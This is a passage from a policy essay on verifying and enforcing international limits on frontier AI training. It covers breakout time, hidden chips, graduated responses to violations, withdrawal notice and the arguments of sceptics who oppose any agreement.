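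Responding in steps is riskier for large training runs, because a cheat can use the sequence as a timetable. A state that knows it will receive a question, then an investigation, then a warning also knows roughly how long it has to finish. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in responding to a secret project means that the agreement can hold only until month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and a two-month delay shortens this to month 10.9. Negotiators could address this by making the precautionary pause the first step, since an operator whose chips are off gains nothing by answering slowly.

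*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that no country will be able to switch off another's chips. Material penalties would then be minor for great powers, which would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation is worth most to a country that expects to keep gaining from trade, and a country about to get a decisive technology might not expect that. A graduated response could therefore work well for years and then fail when a country got close to such a technology, which is when compliance would matter most.

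### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg think an AI agreement would be worse than none. They argue that American companies would obey it because US courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. In a part of the article that they say an AI model largely wrote, they add that a single model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They would rather deny China chips, tools and expertise.

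The general record of arms control gives them some support. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and several of the most important have since ended. But the paper also found that the most durable verification arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it, conditions that could fit AI quite well.

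The point about legal briefs and phishing is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training, which needs thousands of specialised chips for days or weeks. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors inside data centres could make an unapproved run about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. This seems right for declared sites but too optimistic for hidden ones.

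Denying China chips also depends on knowing where chips go. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how poorly the current export controls work, citing an alleged smuggling scheme in Singapore and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Export controls don't need China's consent, but they put no limit on American development and give China no reason to limit its own. That may be acceptable to someone who mainly fears losing to China, but not to someone who fears what either country might build.

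The sceptics are most convincing on enforcement. A government that would respond to a proven violation only with a statement should not sign an agreement whose safety depends on its response. This is a reason to decide how to respond to violations before signing, and perhaps to start with a smaller agreement, but not to assume that every agreement will fail.

### Reserves of time

Whether a government can safely be lenient depends largely on how long it has before a violation becomes dangerous. Arms controllers use the term "breakout time" for the time a state would need to go from compliance to a dangerous capability. Negotiators designed the Iran deal so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb. This gave the other parties time to argue about small violations, such as a tonne of excess heavy water.

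The draft's low training limit creates a reserve of this kind, which Scher and colleagues call "some breathing room". Its size depends on the speed of algorithmic progress. At the threefold yearly improvement that they assume, a 20% overrun uses up about two months of it:

| Limit as a share of the dangerous level | Time until a run at the limit is dangerous | Share used up by a 20% overrun |
|---|---|---|
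| 1% | 50 months | 4% |
| 10% | 25 months | 8% |
| 50% | 8 months | 26% |

Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, so negotiators can't tell which row of the table applies. Even so, an overrun of the same size is much easier to forgive when the limit is low.

Hidden chips reduce this reserve of time. MIRI guesses that the equivalent of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take more than nine months to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit, and 500,000 would take six days. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving existing chips in place may make breakout too fast, and that destroying them might lengthen the time to breakout to a decade or more. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could go on using today's models.

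*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is more optimistic and recommends a US–China agreement called Plan A. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would locate an estimated 98.5% of all chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This doesn't necessarily contradict the six-day figure, since training one large model is much quicker than developing superintelligence from it. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". American officials might well have ambiguous evidence of such a project for years.

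Breakout time can also shrink while everybody complies. Gan assumes that the two countries keep installing chips during the pause, so that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips. The follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheats on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. A rule that allowed ten months to detect and answer a secret project would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. An agreement should shorten its deadlines as computing power grows, or limit the growth.

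A state can also withdraw openly instead of cheating, and proposals differ on how much notice it must give. Finke recommends four months, since the fastest frontier data centre build so far took about that long and members may need to respond to a rival outside the agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months. The longer period gives the remaining members more time to prepare, but a government that feels trapped may cheat instead of giving notice.

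Plan A offers another way to stop breakout time from shrinking. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the agreement broke down, the parties would destroy the computing power they had added since it began, possibly with kill switches controlled by their rivals. In Gan's example, this would keep the follower's catch-up time near its original 12 months. The switches would need the multi-party approval that Baker and colleagues recommend, because otherwise one false alarm could destroy years of a rival's investment.
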